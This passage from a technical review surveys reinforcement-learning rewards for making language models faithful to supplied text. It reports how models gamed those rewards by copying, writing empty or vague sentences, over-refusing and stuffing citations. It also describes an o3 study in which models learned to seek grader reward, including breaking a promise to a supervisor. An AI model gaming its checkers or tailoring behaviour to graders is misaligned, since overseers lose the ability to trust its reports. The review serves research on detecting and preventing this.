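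K is the number of steps, and s_k is 1 for a supported step and 0 for an unsupported one. The format term is −1 if the reply lacks steps or a final answer, and 0 otherwise. Two larger models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, then judged the steps.

| Model | Training | Answers, logic | Answers, Wikipedia | Supported steps (Qwen judge) | Supported steps (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
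| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | Answer reward | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B | Answer reward | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B | Answer reward | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

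The answer reward improved the smallest model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its steps from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding the step score raised faithfulness to 74.6 and improved the answers a little more. The answer reward lowered faithfulness less for the 8B model and not at all for the 4B model. Adding the step score also helped these two models much less, raising faithfulness by 1.0 and 3.0 points over the answer reward alone, based on the Qwen judge's scores. Since the table has one score per setting, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

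The Qwen judge and another Gemma model had helped label the checker's training data, so part of the gain may reflect errors that the checker and the judges share.

The checker was a fairly crude one, a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on steps whose labels the AI judges mostly agreed on. A model of this kind reached an F1 of 68.6 on the human labels, compared with 81.5 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best model tested. Those labels cover unusually hard cases, but the result suggests that a step reward can help without a very accurate checker.

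### Giving each step its own credit

The formula above combines the step scores into one number for the whole chain, so a misread step in an otherwise good chain still gets a positive advantage. Three other methods change the credit each step receives.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) introduces FSPO, a method that scores each sentence of the reasoning. A checker gives a sentence 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the answer reward, and GRPO computes the chain's advantage as usual. FSPO then makes the advantage negative for contradicted sentences in above-average chains and positive for supported sentences in below-average chains. Neutral sentences, such as "Wait", keep the chain's advantage. Because the sentence scores count towards the total reward, the model can also learn from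 a group in which every answer is wrong.

Two groups of researchers independently chose the name FaithRL. The version by Gui and colleagues uses the answer reward described earlier, with a penalty set from the model's initial rates of correct and wrong answers. It then multiplies each step's advantage by a factor. At the setting that worked best, the factor is 0 for unsupported steps in above-average chains and for supported steps in below-average chains, and 1 for all other steps. The check for support is stricter than a test of faithfulness, because a step passes only if it relies on the facts needed for the answer. An accurate sentence about an irrelevant passage therefore fails.

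In Nie and colleagues' FaithRL, every token receives a reward of −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, tokens in faithful sentences receive 1 and those in unfaithful sentences receive −1. FaithRL then subtracts the average reward over all tokens in the group to get the advantages. It also penalises repetition, since a model could otherwise gain rewards by restating supported facts.

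The second part of this method is called resampling. When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the program cuts the chain there and has the model continue from the last faithful sentence. Training can then compare two continuations of the same beginning. If the first chain earns R and the second R′, the shared beginning gets the average, (R + R′)/2, while the old continuation gets R and the new one gets R′. With rewards of 0.2 and 1, the beginning gets 0.6, the old continuation 0.2 and the new one 1.

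The table shows how each rule changes the probability of a step, assuming that chains with right answers score above average and the others below. It leaves out resampling and the repetition penalties.

| Method | Right answer, supported step | Right answer, misread step | Wrong answer, supported step | Wrong answer, misread step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | Up | Up | Down | Down |
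| Li and Ng | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Gui and colleagues | Up | No push | No push | Down |
| Nie and colleagues | Up | Down | Down | Down |

The methods differ most in how they treat supported steps that precede a wrong answer. Li and Ng's rule reinforces such a step even if it is irrelevant to the question, while Nie and colleagues' rule penalizes accurate reading because of a later mistake.

### Results and ablations

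Li and Ng trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 math problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HaluEval, where the model must pick out the factual answer, rose from 48% to 83%. In the training curves, the full method also stayed ahead of a version of GRPO that added the step scores only to the total reward. Using more than 2,000 evidence questions didn't improve results on HaluEval any further, so this kind of training doesn't seem to need a large dataset. But the three hallucination benchmarks test whether answers are factual, not whether they follow a supplied text.

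FSPO did less well when other researchers tested it with supplied passages. Nie and colleagues found that it raised the share of faithful answers by 3.3 percentage points for the DeepSeek model and by less than half a point for two Qwen3 models. Gui and colleagues found that it helped Llama-3.1-8B but left Qwen2.5-7B with more wrong answers than prompting alone. Both groups were proposing a rival method. Half of the questions in Gui and colleagues' tests also called for a refusal, which Li and Ng had not designed FSPO to teach.

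Gui and colleagues trained models on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four facts, and tested them on three datasets of this kind. Half of the test questions lacked a necessary passage. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-7B, counting a justified refusal as correct.

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO, answer reward | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the adjusted penalty only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
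| With the step credit only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Each change alone reduced the number of correct answers. Together they halved the wrong answers and barely reduced the total number of correct responses, counting correct refusals. Compared with GRPO, the full method correctly answered fewer of the answerable questions (71% against 78%) but correctly refused more of the unanswerable ones (94% against 87%).

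The study's main measure is a "truthful helpfulness score", which is the share of correct answers minus x₀/y₀ times the share of wrong ones. Here x₀ and y₀ are the initial shares of correct and wrong answers. The score is proportional to the average answer reward, which the method maximises, so it favours the method over its rivals. The plain rates in the table are a fairer comparison.

During training, the share of steps that passed the strict check rose from 51% to 83%, while GRPO with an answer reward did not meaningfully improve it. Some of this rise probably came from dropping irrelevant steps, since GRPO writes more than twice as many in the published examples. The method also needs a list of the facts behind each answer. MuSiQue provides the material for such a list, but a company's own documents would not. Llama-3.3-70B checked the steps, and training took 14% more computing time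 than GRPO.

Nie and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,000 questions. The table shows the DeepSeek model's results, averaged over five question sets, when they removed parts of the method.

| Training | Faithful answers | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |
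| Without the penalty for repeated phrases | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without the penalty for restated sentences | 77.9% | 61.1 |

With step scoring but no resampling, the answers were barely more faithful than before training, although their accuracy improved. Training apparently also had to include a better continuation from the point where the reasoning went wrong. The answer-only run may not be a fair baseline, because rewarding right answers oddly lowered the answer score. The two Qwen3 models started out more faithful, and the full method raised their share of faithful answers by only 2.2 and 1.3 points.

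The method improved the reasoning itself. On NewsQA, the share of unfaithful sentences in reasoning chains that reached the right answer fell from 21% to 8% for the DeepSeek model and from 8% to 5% for Qwen3-1.7B.

The choice of checker mattered a great deal. The main experiments used HHEM-2.1, a model built to detect hallucinations. Training with HHEM-2.1 raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of faithful answers from 90% to 91%, while training with Qwen3-8B as the checker lowered it to 83%. Qwen3-0.6B also became less faithful when Qwen3-8B was the checker. A general model therefore needs testing before it is used as a checker, even though a crude checker worked in Pham and colleagues' experiment.

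On the trick questions written by GPT-5.2, the DeepSeek model gave faithful answers 41% of the time before training, 53% after training on the answer reward and 66% after the full method. The answer reward alone helped, although the researchers argue that it leads to worse errors on such questions. That gain is hard to interpret because they chose questions that the untrained model had failed, so almost any change to the model might have raised the score.

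### Scoring the links in a search

Some models find their own context by reasoning, sending a search query, reading the results and repeating until they are ready to answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores three links in this process: whether the reasoning makes proper use of the search results, whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, and whether the last piece of reasoning supports the answer.

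Their method, VERITAS, rewards right answers and adds small rewards for two of these links. It gives the use of search results a weight of 0.05 and support for the answer a weight of 0.02. The queries get no reward because they usually followed from the thinking already. The table shows averages over seven question sets for Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter search model, trained with different rewards.

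| Reward | Exact answers | Thinking uses the results | Thinking supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Right answer and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Right answer and use of results | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Right answer and support for the answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Right answer and both links | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The second row shows how much a minor change to the reward can matter. The version that was also rewarded for correct formatting gave slightly more right answers, so it would seem like an improvement if only the answers were measured. But it often went straight from the search results to the next query without discussing what it had found, and it tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer.

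Rewarding the use of search results improved the support for the answer about as much as rewarding that support directly. However, weighting the new rewards above 0.05 made performance worse, and applying them from the start of training slightly reduced accuracy, so Xu and colleagues phased them in after the first pass through the data.

The measurements are also weaker than they appear in the table. The same model scored the use of results both during training and in the evaluation afterwards. It was trained on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one of the researchers compared its scores with their own on only 50 examples. The test for whether the thinking supported the answer was a simple text match, which a model can pass by writing its answer once in the thinking.

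### What a checker of written steps can miss

All five methods rely on other models to label the steps. Nie and colleagues compared HHEM-2.1 with human labels on 200 replies and found 86% precision and 83% recall. These figures are good for a reward, but they come from one model's replies to one question set. In Pham and colleagues' data, most training labels come from cases where the AI judges agreed, so a checker trained on them gets few examples of the hard cases that the human annotators handled.

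The models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may have less to gain. In the chains that Pham and colleagues' annotators labelled, open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters had unsupported steps 24% of the time, compared with 44% for open models with 7 to 14 billion.

A more basic limit is that a reward based only on the text can't measure whether the written steps produced the answer. Training could therefore improve the written steps without changing how the model chooses its answers, and none of these experiments rules this out.

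To test for this, researchers would have to change or delete a step and see whether the answer changes. Nie and colleagues do something similar in their search for key sentences, where they hide a sentence and measure the effect on the answer's probability, but they used this only for analysis. A reward based on this measurement would resemble Tan and colleagues' likelihood reward, with steps removed instead of documents. Accurate steps help a reader check an answer against the article whether or not the answer depends on them, but they are less useful for predicting what the model will do with the next article.

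## Tests of how models exploit a faithfulness reward

In some of the experiments above, models raised the reward without improving their answers. Summaries shrank to half their length, long answers became pieces copied from the context, and one model began to say "I don't know" to most questions about obscure subjects. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied such effects directly in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained models on a standard faithfulness reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported, and recorded what the models did to raise it.

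### Why copying raises the reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. All other sentences count as the model's own. A copied sentence is nearly always supported, because the passages contain almost the same words. On ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself, compared with 4.2% of those it copied. A difference also appears in RAGTruth, where people marked the unsupported parts of model responses, so the checker alone doesn't explain it. In that collection, 12.2% of the models' own sentences contain errors, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones.

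The effect on the reward follows from counting. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are the model's own, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of each that the checker accepts. The number of supported sentences is then n_c s_c + n_a s_a. Dividing by n, and writing ρ for the copied share n_c/n, gives

$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, s_c is 95.8% for copied sentences and s_a is 84.7% for the model's own. An answer that copies three sentences in ten has an expected reward of 84.7 + 0.3 × 11.1, or 88.0%. If it copies eight in ten, the expected reward rises to 93.6%, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. GRPO can turn a small difference like this into large advantages because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

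The formula holds the two support rates fixed, but they change during training. At the fixed rates, a fully copied answer would score 95.8%. Plain GRPO reached 98.9%, so the model must also have raised its reward in some other way.

### One reward, several hacks

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question, as it might accept "The song was released" for a question about a song. The percentage of empty sentences is out of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself. The last column is the share of known short answers that appear in the model's answers.

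| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
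| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

After training with plain GRPO, the model mostly answered by quoting a line from the passages. The share of answers that contained no sentence of the model's own rose from 15% to 81%. Judged by the reward alone, the model was near-perfect in faithfulness, but the share of known answers fell by more than a third.

With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Pham, Vu and colleagues tested only one strength, β = 0.04. They argue that a stronger penalty would not help, because the model that best satisfies the penalised objective would still produce more of whatever raises the reward, and a larger β would reduce the useful gain along with the hack.

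The copy penalty subtracts a small multiple of the copied share from the reward. Pham, Vu and colleagues chose the multiple so that, by the formula above, a copied sentence earns no more than one the model writes itself. Under this penalty, the model refused 64.5% of the questions. Its reward stayed at 92%, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals as supported. According to a separate judge model, 47% of the refusals under this penalty, across the study's four models and five question sets, were on questions that the passages answered at least in part.

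DPO also increased copying. Its preference pairs were the untrained model's answers ranked by the same reward, so the preferred answer often copied more. Copying still rose a little when the two answers in each pair copied almost equally. Training on these matched pairs damaged the known answers least, but it also raised the reward least.

Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward differently. After plain GRPO, its answers were about eight words long, and the most common sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8%, but its answers contained only 0.5% of the known short answers. Less than 5% of its words were copied, so a developer who monitored only copying would have thought the training had gone well.

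Copying can be acceptable, since a copied sentence is faithful and a lawyer, for example, may prefer the exact words of a contract. Pham, Vu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary faithfulness reward already suits people who want quotations. The drop in known answers is better evidence of harm than the copying itself, because it means many of the quoted sentences didn't answer the question.

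### Rewarding only the model's own sentences

GRPO makes these problems worse by giving every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. Pham, Vu and colleagues checked which sentences it would reinforce in the untrained models' answers. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, it would have reinforced copied ones (72.0%) almost as often as supported, informative ones that the models wrote themselves (75.5%). It would also have reinforced 58.8% of the empty ones.

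Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives each sentence its own credit. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence gets 0. For any other sentence, the credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The method then computes advantages as GRPO does, but compares each sentence with every sentence in all the answers to that question.

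Suppose a group contains two answers to the Peru question, each two sentences long. In the first, the model copies one sentence and writes another that the checker supports with p = 0.9. The second has one empty sentence and one that gives the wrong month.

| Answer | Sentence | Credit | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage with sentence credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A sentence copied from the article | 0 | 1 | −0.58 |
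| First | Keiko Fujimori became Peru's president in July. | 0.85 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Second | Peru has a president. | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Second | Fujimori took office in June. | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence as strongly as the good one, because the checker accepts everything in the first answer. With sentence credit, only the good sentence has a positive advantage. Pham, Vu and colleagues prove that a sentence failing any of the three tests always has the lowest advantage in its group.

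They trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 3,689 questions and tested each on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. Gemma-4-31B, which was also not used in training, judged the sentences that the models wrote themselves. The table gives averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B. All the trained versions include a KL penalty. In the fourth row, each sentence is scored only for support, without the tests for copying and emptiness.

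| Training | Own sentences unsupported | Own sentences supported, per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 5% |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 23% |
| The same, with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 80% |
| Support, sentence by sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 12% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty produced the lowest error rate in the table but also the least useful model, which refused four out of five questions. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate (by a median of 38%) and raised the number of supported sentences (by a median of 46%).

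Removing either of the two extra tests made the results worse. Without the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words, more than before training. Without the test for emptiness, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Human annotators judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 ELI5 questions and found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of a quarter. With Gemma as the judge, the reduction for the same model and question set was 38%. The error rates also depend heavily on the judge. On ELI5, Gemma classed 6% of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences as unsupported, while two other checkers classed 10% and 29% as unsupported.

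The answers as a whole didn't clearly improve. Two judge models rated them about equal to the untrained models' answers. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 comparisons and the untrained model's in 12, and called the rest ties.

A model could also learn to pass the copy test by changing a few words of the copied text, since the test only matches exact phrases. Pham, Vu and colleagues checked for this and found fewer close paraphrases after training than before in 17 of the 20 combinations. But their runs lasted only 922 steps, and a longer run would give a model more time to learn to do this.

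The most serious gap is that the method never rewards a model for refusing to answer. It almost eliminated refusals in Qwen3.5-9B, but the untrained models had usually been right to refuse. According to Gemma, the passages did not answer the question in 85% of those cases. The trained models answered most of these questions anyway. On these questions, they won only 32% of the comparisons with the untrained models' refusals, counting a tie as half a win. So the method prevents copying, empty answers and needless refusals, but encourages models to answer when they should refuse. Pham, Vu and colleagues suggest adding a reward for justified refusals, such as the one implicit in Song and colleagues' pairs, but they haven't tested the combination.

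### Saying less and saying it vaguely

Even without copying, a model can raise the share of supported sentences by leaving out the uncertain ones. Suppose it could write four sentences with chances of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of being supported. Writing all four would give an expected reward of 81% and an average of 3.25 supported sentences. Writing only the first would raise the expected reward to 95%, but the reader would lose more than two thirds of the supported content. A model can also raise its expected reward by being vague, because "Fujimori took office in 2026" is less likely to be wrong than "Fujimori took office in July 2026".

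Chen and colleagues report that models exploited VeriScore, their graded reward for factual answers, in both of these ways, making fewer claims and more generic ones. They consider their yes/no reward more robust. It may work better partly because it doesn't penalize details that the web pages don't mention. The reason can't be that a yes/no reward discourages short answers. If the four sentences above are independent and all must have support, the full answer passes 41% of the time and the single sentence 95%.

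Yes/no rewards are not always safer. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward from a judge of harmful content. The harm that the judge missed decreased when they used the judge's probability directly as the reward, but increased in a Llama model when they rounded the probability to yes or no.

### Gaming the search for evidence

A model that searches for its own context can also raise its reward by choosing what to retrieve. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical exam questions. The model searches clinical guidelines, drug data and research abstracts, then writes a summary of the evidence with numbered citations and gives its answer.

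The researchers started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then tried several rewards. In the table, a claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of its cited passages supports it. The last column shows how well the summary matches the claims physicians thought it should contain.

| Training | Right answers | Fabricated claims | Match with physicians' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
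| SFT | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward for right answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| Without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Without any score for support | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| Without the penalty for searching | 74.9% | 5.8% | 81.5 |

Rewarding the model only for right answers made it more accurate but nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly recommends a heart drug but cites a trial as finding a 38% reduction in events when it found 14%. A doctor who trusted the citation would overestimate the drug's benefit.

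The full reward for a reply with T searches is

$$R = r_{\text{answer}}\cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{support}} > 0] + 0.5\, r_{\text{support}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{relevance}} - 0.1\min\left(\tfrac{T}{8},\,1\right)$$

The first term gives a correct answer its point only if every claim scores above 0.7 when a checker compares it with the passages it cites. r_support is the claims' average score if they all pass and −0.5 if any fails. The relevance term is the share of searches that return something related to the query.

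Suppose the model makes three relevant searches. A right answer whose claims all score 0.9 earns a reward of 1.61. If one claim fails, the reward drops to −0.09. A wrong answer with well-supported claims earns 0.61, which is more than the model gets for a right answer with a fabricated citation.

The other terms are meant to stop two ways of gaming the search. A model might retrieve very little, so that it has no evidence to be faithful to. The reward therefore treats a reply without searches as unsupported. A model might also retrieve a great deal and attach many citations to each claim, because only the checker's highest score for each claim counts. If the checker wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 10% of the time for each passage, independently, a claim with five citations would pass 41% of the time.

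The experiments give little evidence that the second kind of gaming was a real problem. Removing the search penalty raised fabricated claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%. The gate and the support score mattered much more. No experiment removed both the search penalty and the relevance term, so it's unclear whether the other parts would be enough without them.

Chen, Zhang and Cai also checked whether the model copied from the passages or wrote vaguely. The full model's wording was slightly closer to the passages than it had been after SFT, and it named slightly more specific medical terms per sentence than the model trained only on right answers. Neither hack seems to have become dominant. This may be partly because most of the reward still came from the right answer, and an empty or irrelevant quotation would not help the model find it.

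They then replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions. The full model's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 58.5%, while the accuracy of the model trained only on right answers fell from 74.6% to 69.4%. The drops are approximate because the starting figures appear to come from the full tests and the others from 800 sampled questions. Still, the full model's larger drop is good evidence that its answers depended on what it retrieved. It also means that irrelevant search results reduce the full model's accuracy more.

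### Predicting the first loophole

All of these hacks became visible only after training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a trainer can predict such hacks. They used language models that judge mathematics answers by comparing them with a known solution. These judges sometimes accept replies that contain no mathematics, and the paper studied 14 kinds of such replies, including meaningless text and bare assertions that the answer is correct.

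GRPO can reinforce a loophole only when the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{model produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

N, the number of replies in each training step, was 256 in their runs. Suppose a model produces one kind of bad reply 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of these. The exposure is then 3.1 rewarded replies per step. If the model produces a second kind 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of these, the exposure is 2.3. The model should exploit the first kind sooner, although the judge accepts a much larger share of the second.

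The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced these kinds of replies by itself in only 19 of 174,760 samples. The researchers therefore mixed bad replies into a short round of SFT, with each kind making up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. They then ran GRPO against seven different judges.

The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the loophole with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first loophole in 6 of these runs, and the model's production rate alone in 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two kinds of bad reply, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. They recorded the predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs. When they blocked one loophole in four of the original runs, exposure correctly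 predicted the next one in three.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. Two closely related judges correctly assessed 97.9% and 93.3% of ordinary answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

The model exploited the reward only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of the replies to these problems, so an accepted reply had an advantage of nearly 2 relative to its group. They accepted almost two thirds of the replies to easy problems, where the advantage was about 0.7. This fits the theory of yes/no rewards, in which the use of a loophole can grow more when fewer answers pass at the start. The result suggests that a faithfulness reward is easiest to exploit on questions that the model rarely answers well.

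The prediction covers only the first loophole a model exploits. In several runs, the model later switched to a second one that the judge accepted more readily. A similar switch might explain why, under the faithfulness reward, Llama-3.1-8B ended up writing empty sentences, which the checker almost always accepted. Before training it copied even more than Qwen3.5-9B did, so copying should have been the obvious hack. The explanation remains a guess, because the published figures for that run show only its final state.

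Lyu and colleagues tested one small model on mathematics, with loopholes that they had planted and knew how to recognise. The approach should still be useful for faithfulness training, because sampling a few thousand answers takes far less compute than a failed training run. But a trainer would need to measure how much reward each kind of useless answer receives, whether or not the checker has judged it correctly. A checker is usually right to accept a copied sentence, so an audit of false acceptances would miss copying.

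### Pleasing graders in general

A model that copies may have acquired a habit that happened to earn rewards, without learning anything about its checker. A more worrying possibility is that training teaches a model to work out what its grader rewards and to do that, whatever its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they point out that a model can cheat out of narrow habit without reasoning about rewards, and that a reward-seeking model can behave well.

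A model that copies from the context out of habit would do so whoever reads its answer, but a reward-seeking model might follow the context when cues suggest a checker will read its answer and rely on memory otherwise. Its test scores would then overstate how faithful it is in ordinary use.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the company's leaders want the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour:

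$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{behaviour}\mid \text{grader rewards it}) - P(\text{behaviour}\mid \text{leaders want it})$$

In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The gap also tended to grow in tests of coding style, though the trend varied by test.

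In a test of coding style, the average gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, also widened from 33 to 86 points after other researchers trained it to exploit its rewards. Copying from a passage may not have the same effect, because this model had learned to cheat deliberately and extensively.

Such behaviour may also be limited to situations that resemble training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on tasks that were easy to game. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

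Theory suggests when reward-seeking should emerge. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that GRPO spreads traits that merely correlate with the reward, but only if the model already displays them. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The intuition is that working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task, while a habit such as copying helps with only one.

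By this reasoning, a few hundred steps of training against a single checker should mostly produce narrow habits. The risk would be greater if a developer added a faithfulness reward to a large and varied training run like o3's. None of the faithfulness experiments described so far measured a grader gap, but the method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could teach one copy of a trained model that graders reward answers from the context while users want answers from memory, and teach another copy the reverse. If the copies then followed different sources, the model's faithfulness would depend on what it had been taught about graders.

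## Experiments that vary the training data and the test conditions

Even with a reward that has no loopholes, a model learns only what its training questions require. If every training passage contains the answer, training doesn't teach the model to recognize when the answer is missing. A few studies keep the training method fixed and change only the data, which tests the claim about dataset size and quality more directly than comparing datasets from different papers.

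### One question with two passages

Zhang and colleagues measured answer and abstention accuracy with a benchmark called PFaithBench. One question is what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852. The insufficient passage is identical but omits the state and the year.

The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs of contexts. Of these, 1,000 have multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, and the insufficient version replaces one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. Another 762 have questions from SQuAD that need only one passage. The remaining 1,582 use 791 questions from ConFiQA, each once with true passages and once with false ones. For SQuAD and ConFiQA, a language model created the insufficient version by removing the key information. Two postgraduate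 students then discarded between a fifth and a quarter of these rewrites.

Because the question stays the same, both replies can count towards one score. If y⁺ is the reply to the sufficient context and y⁻ the reply to the insufficient one, then

$$\text{strict accuracy} = P(y^+ \text{ is correct and } y^- \text{ is "I don't know"})$$

Decision accuracy is a looser version that counts any answer as y⁺, right or wrong. Strict accuracy can be much lower than the two separate scores. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly when the context was sufficient and declined to answer 43.4% when it wasn't, but it did both for only 30.0% of the questions.

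Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 models they tested over-answered more than they over-abstained, although the averages in their table give 34. (Twelve Qwen models count twice, once with written reasoning and once without.) Llama-3.1-8B over-answered 48.7% of the time and over-abstained 8.7% of the time. Written reasoning often increased over-answering, for example from 28% to 57% for Qwen3.6-27B. But it lowered the rate from 32% to 17% for Qwen3.5-9B, which then had the highest strict accuracy of any model, 64.4%. The researchers suspect that this imbalance is common because ordinary reinforcement learning treats a justified refusal as a wrong answer, the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

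Some of the over-answers are easy to defend. One false passage says that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan. When that sentence was removed, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish", reasoning from the passage's remaining statement that she was born in Havana. The reply counts as an error because the prompt said not to guess, but many readers would accept the inference.

### When the source of a question gives away the label

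Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO. When the context is sufficient, a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1, as before. When the context is insufficient, "I don't know" earns +1 and any answer earns −1, even if it is true.

Let s be the chance, as far as the model can tell, that the context is sufficient, and p the chance that its answer would then be right. Answering earns sp − (1 − s) on average, and declining earns (1 − s) − s. Answering therefore pays when

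$$s > \frac{2}{3+p}$$

This threshold rises only from 50% for a model that would always be right to 67% for one that would always be wrong. The reward therefore depends mainly on how well the model estimates s, and the model can use any clue that predicts the label, including the question's style.

To test for such shortcuts, the researchers trained models on three versions of the data. In the first, all the answerable examples were multi-hop questions and all the unanswerable ones were single-hop questions from SQuAD. The second version swapped the two sources. The third, paired version included each question with both of its contexts, with questions from both sources. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

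| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Multi-hop: strict accuracy | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 30.0% | 45.4% | 6.0% | 39.5% |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% | 1.4% | 61.7% | 31.5% |
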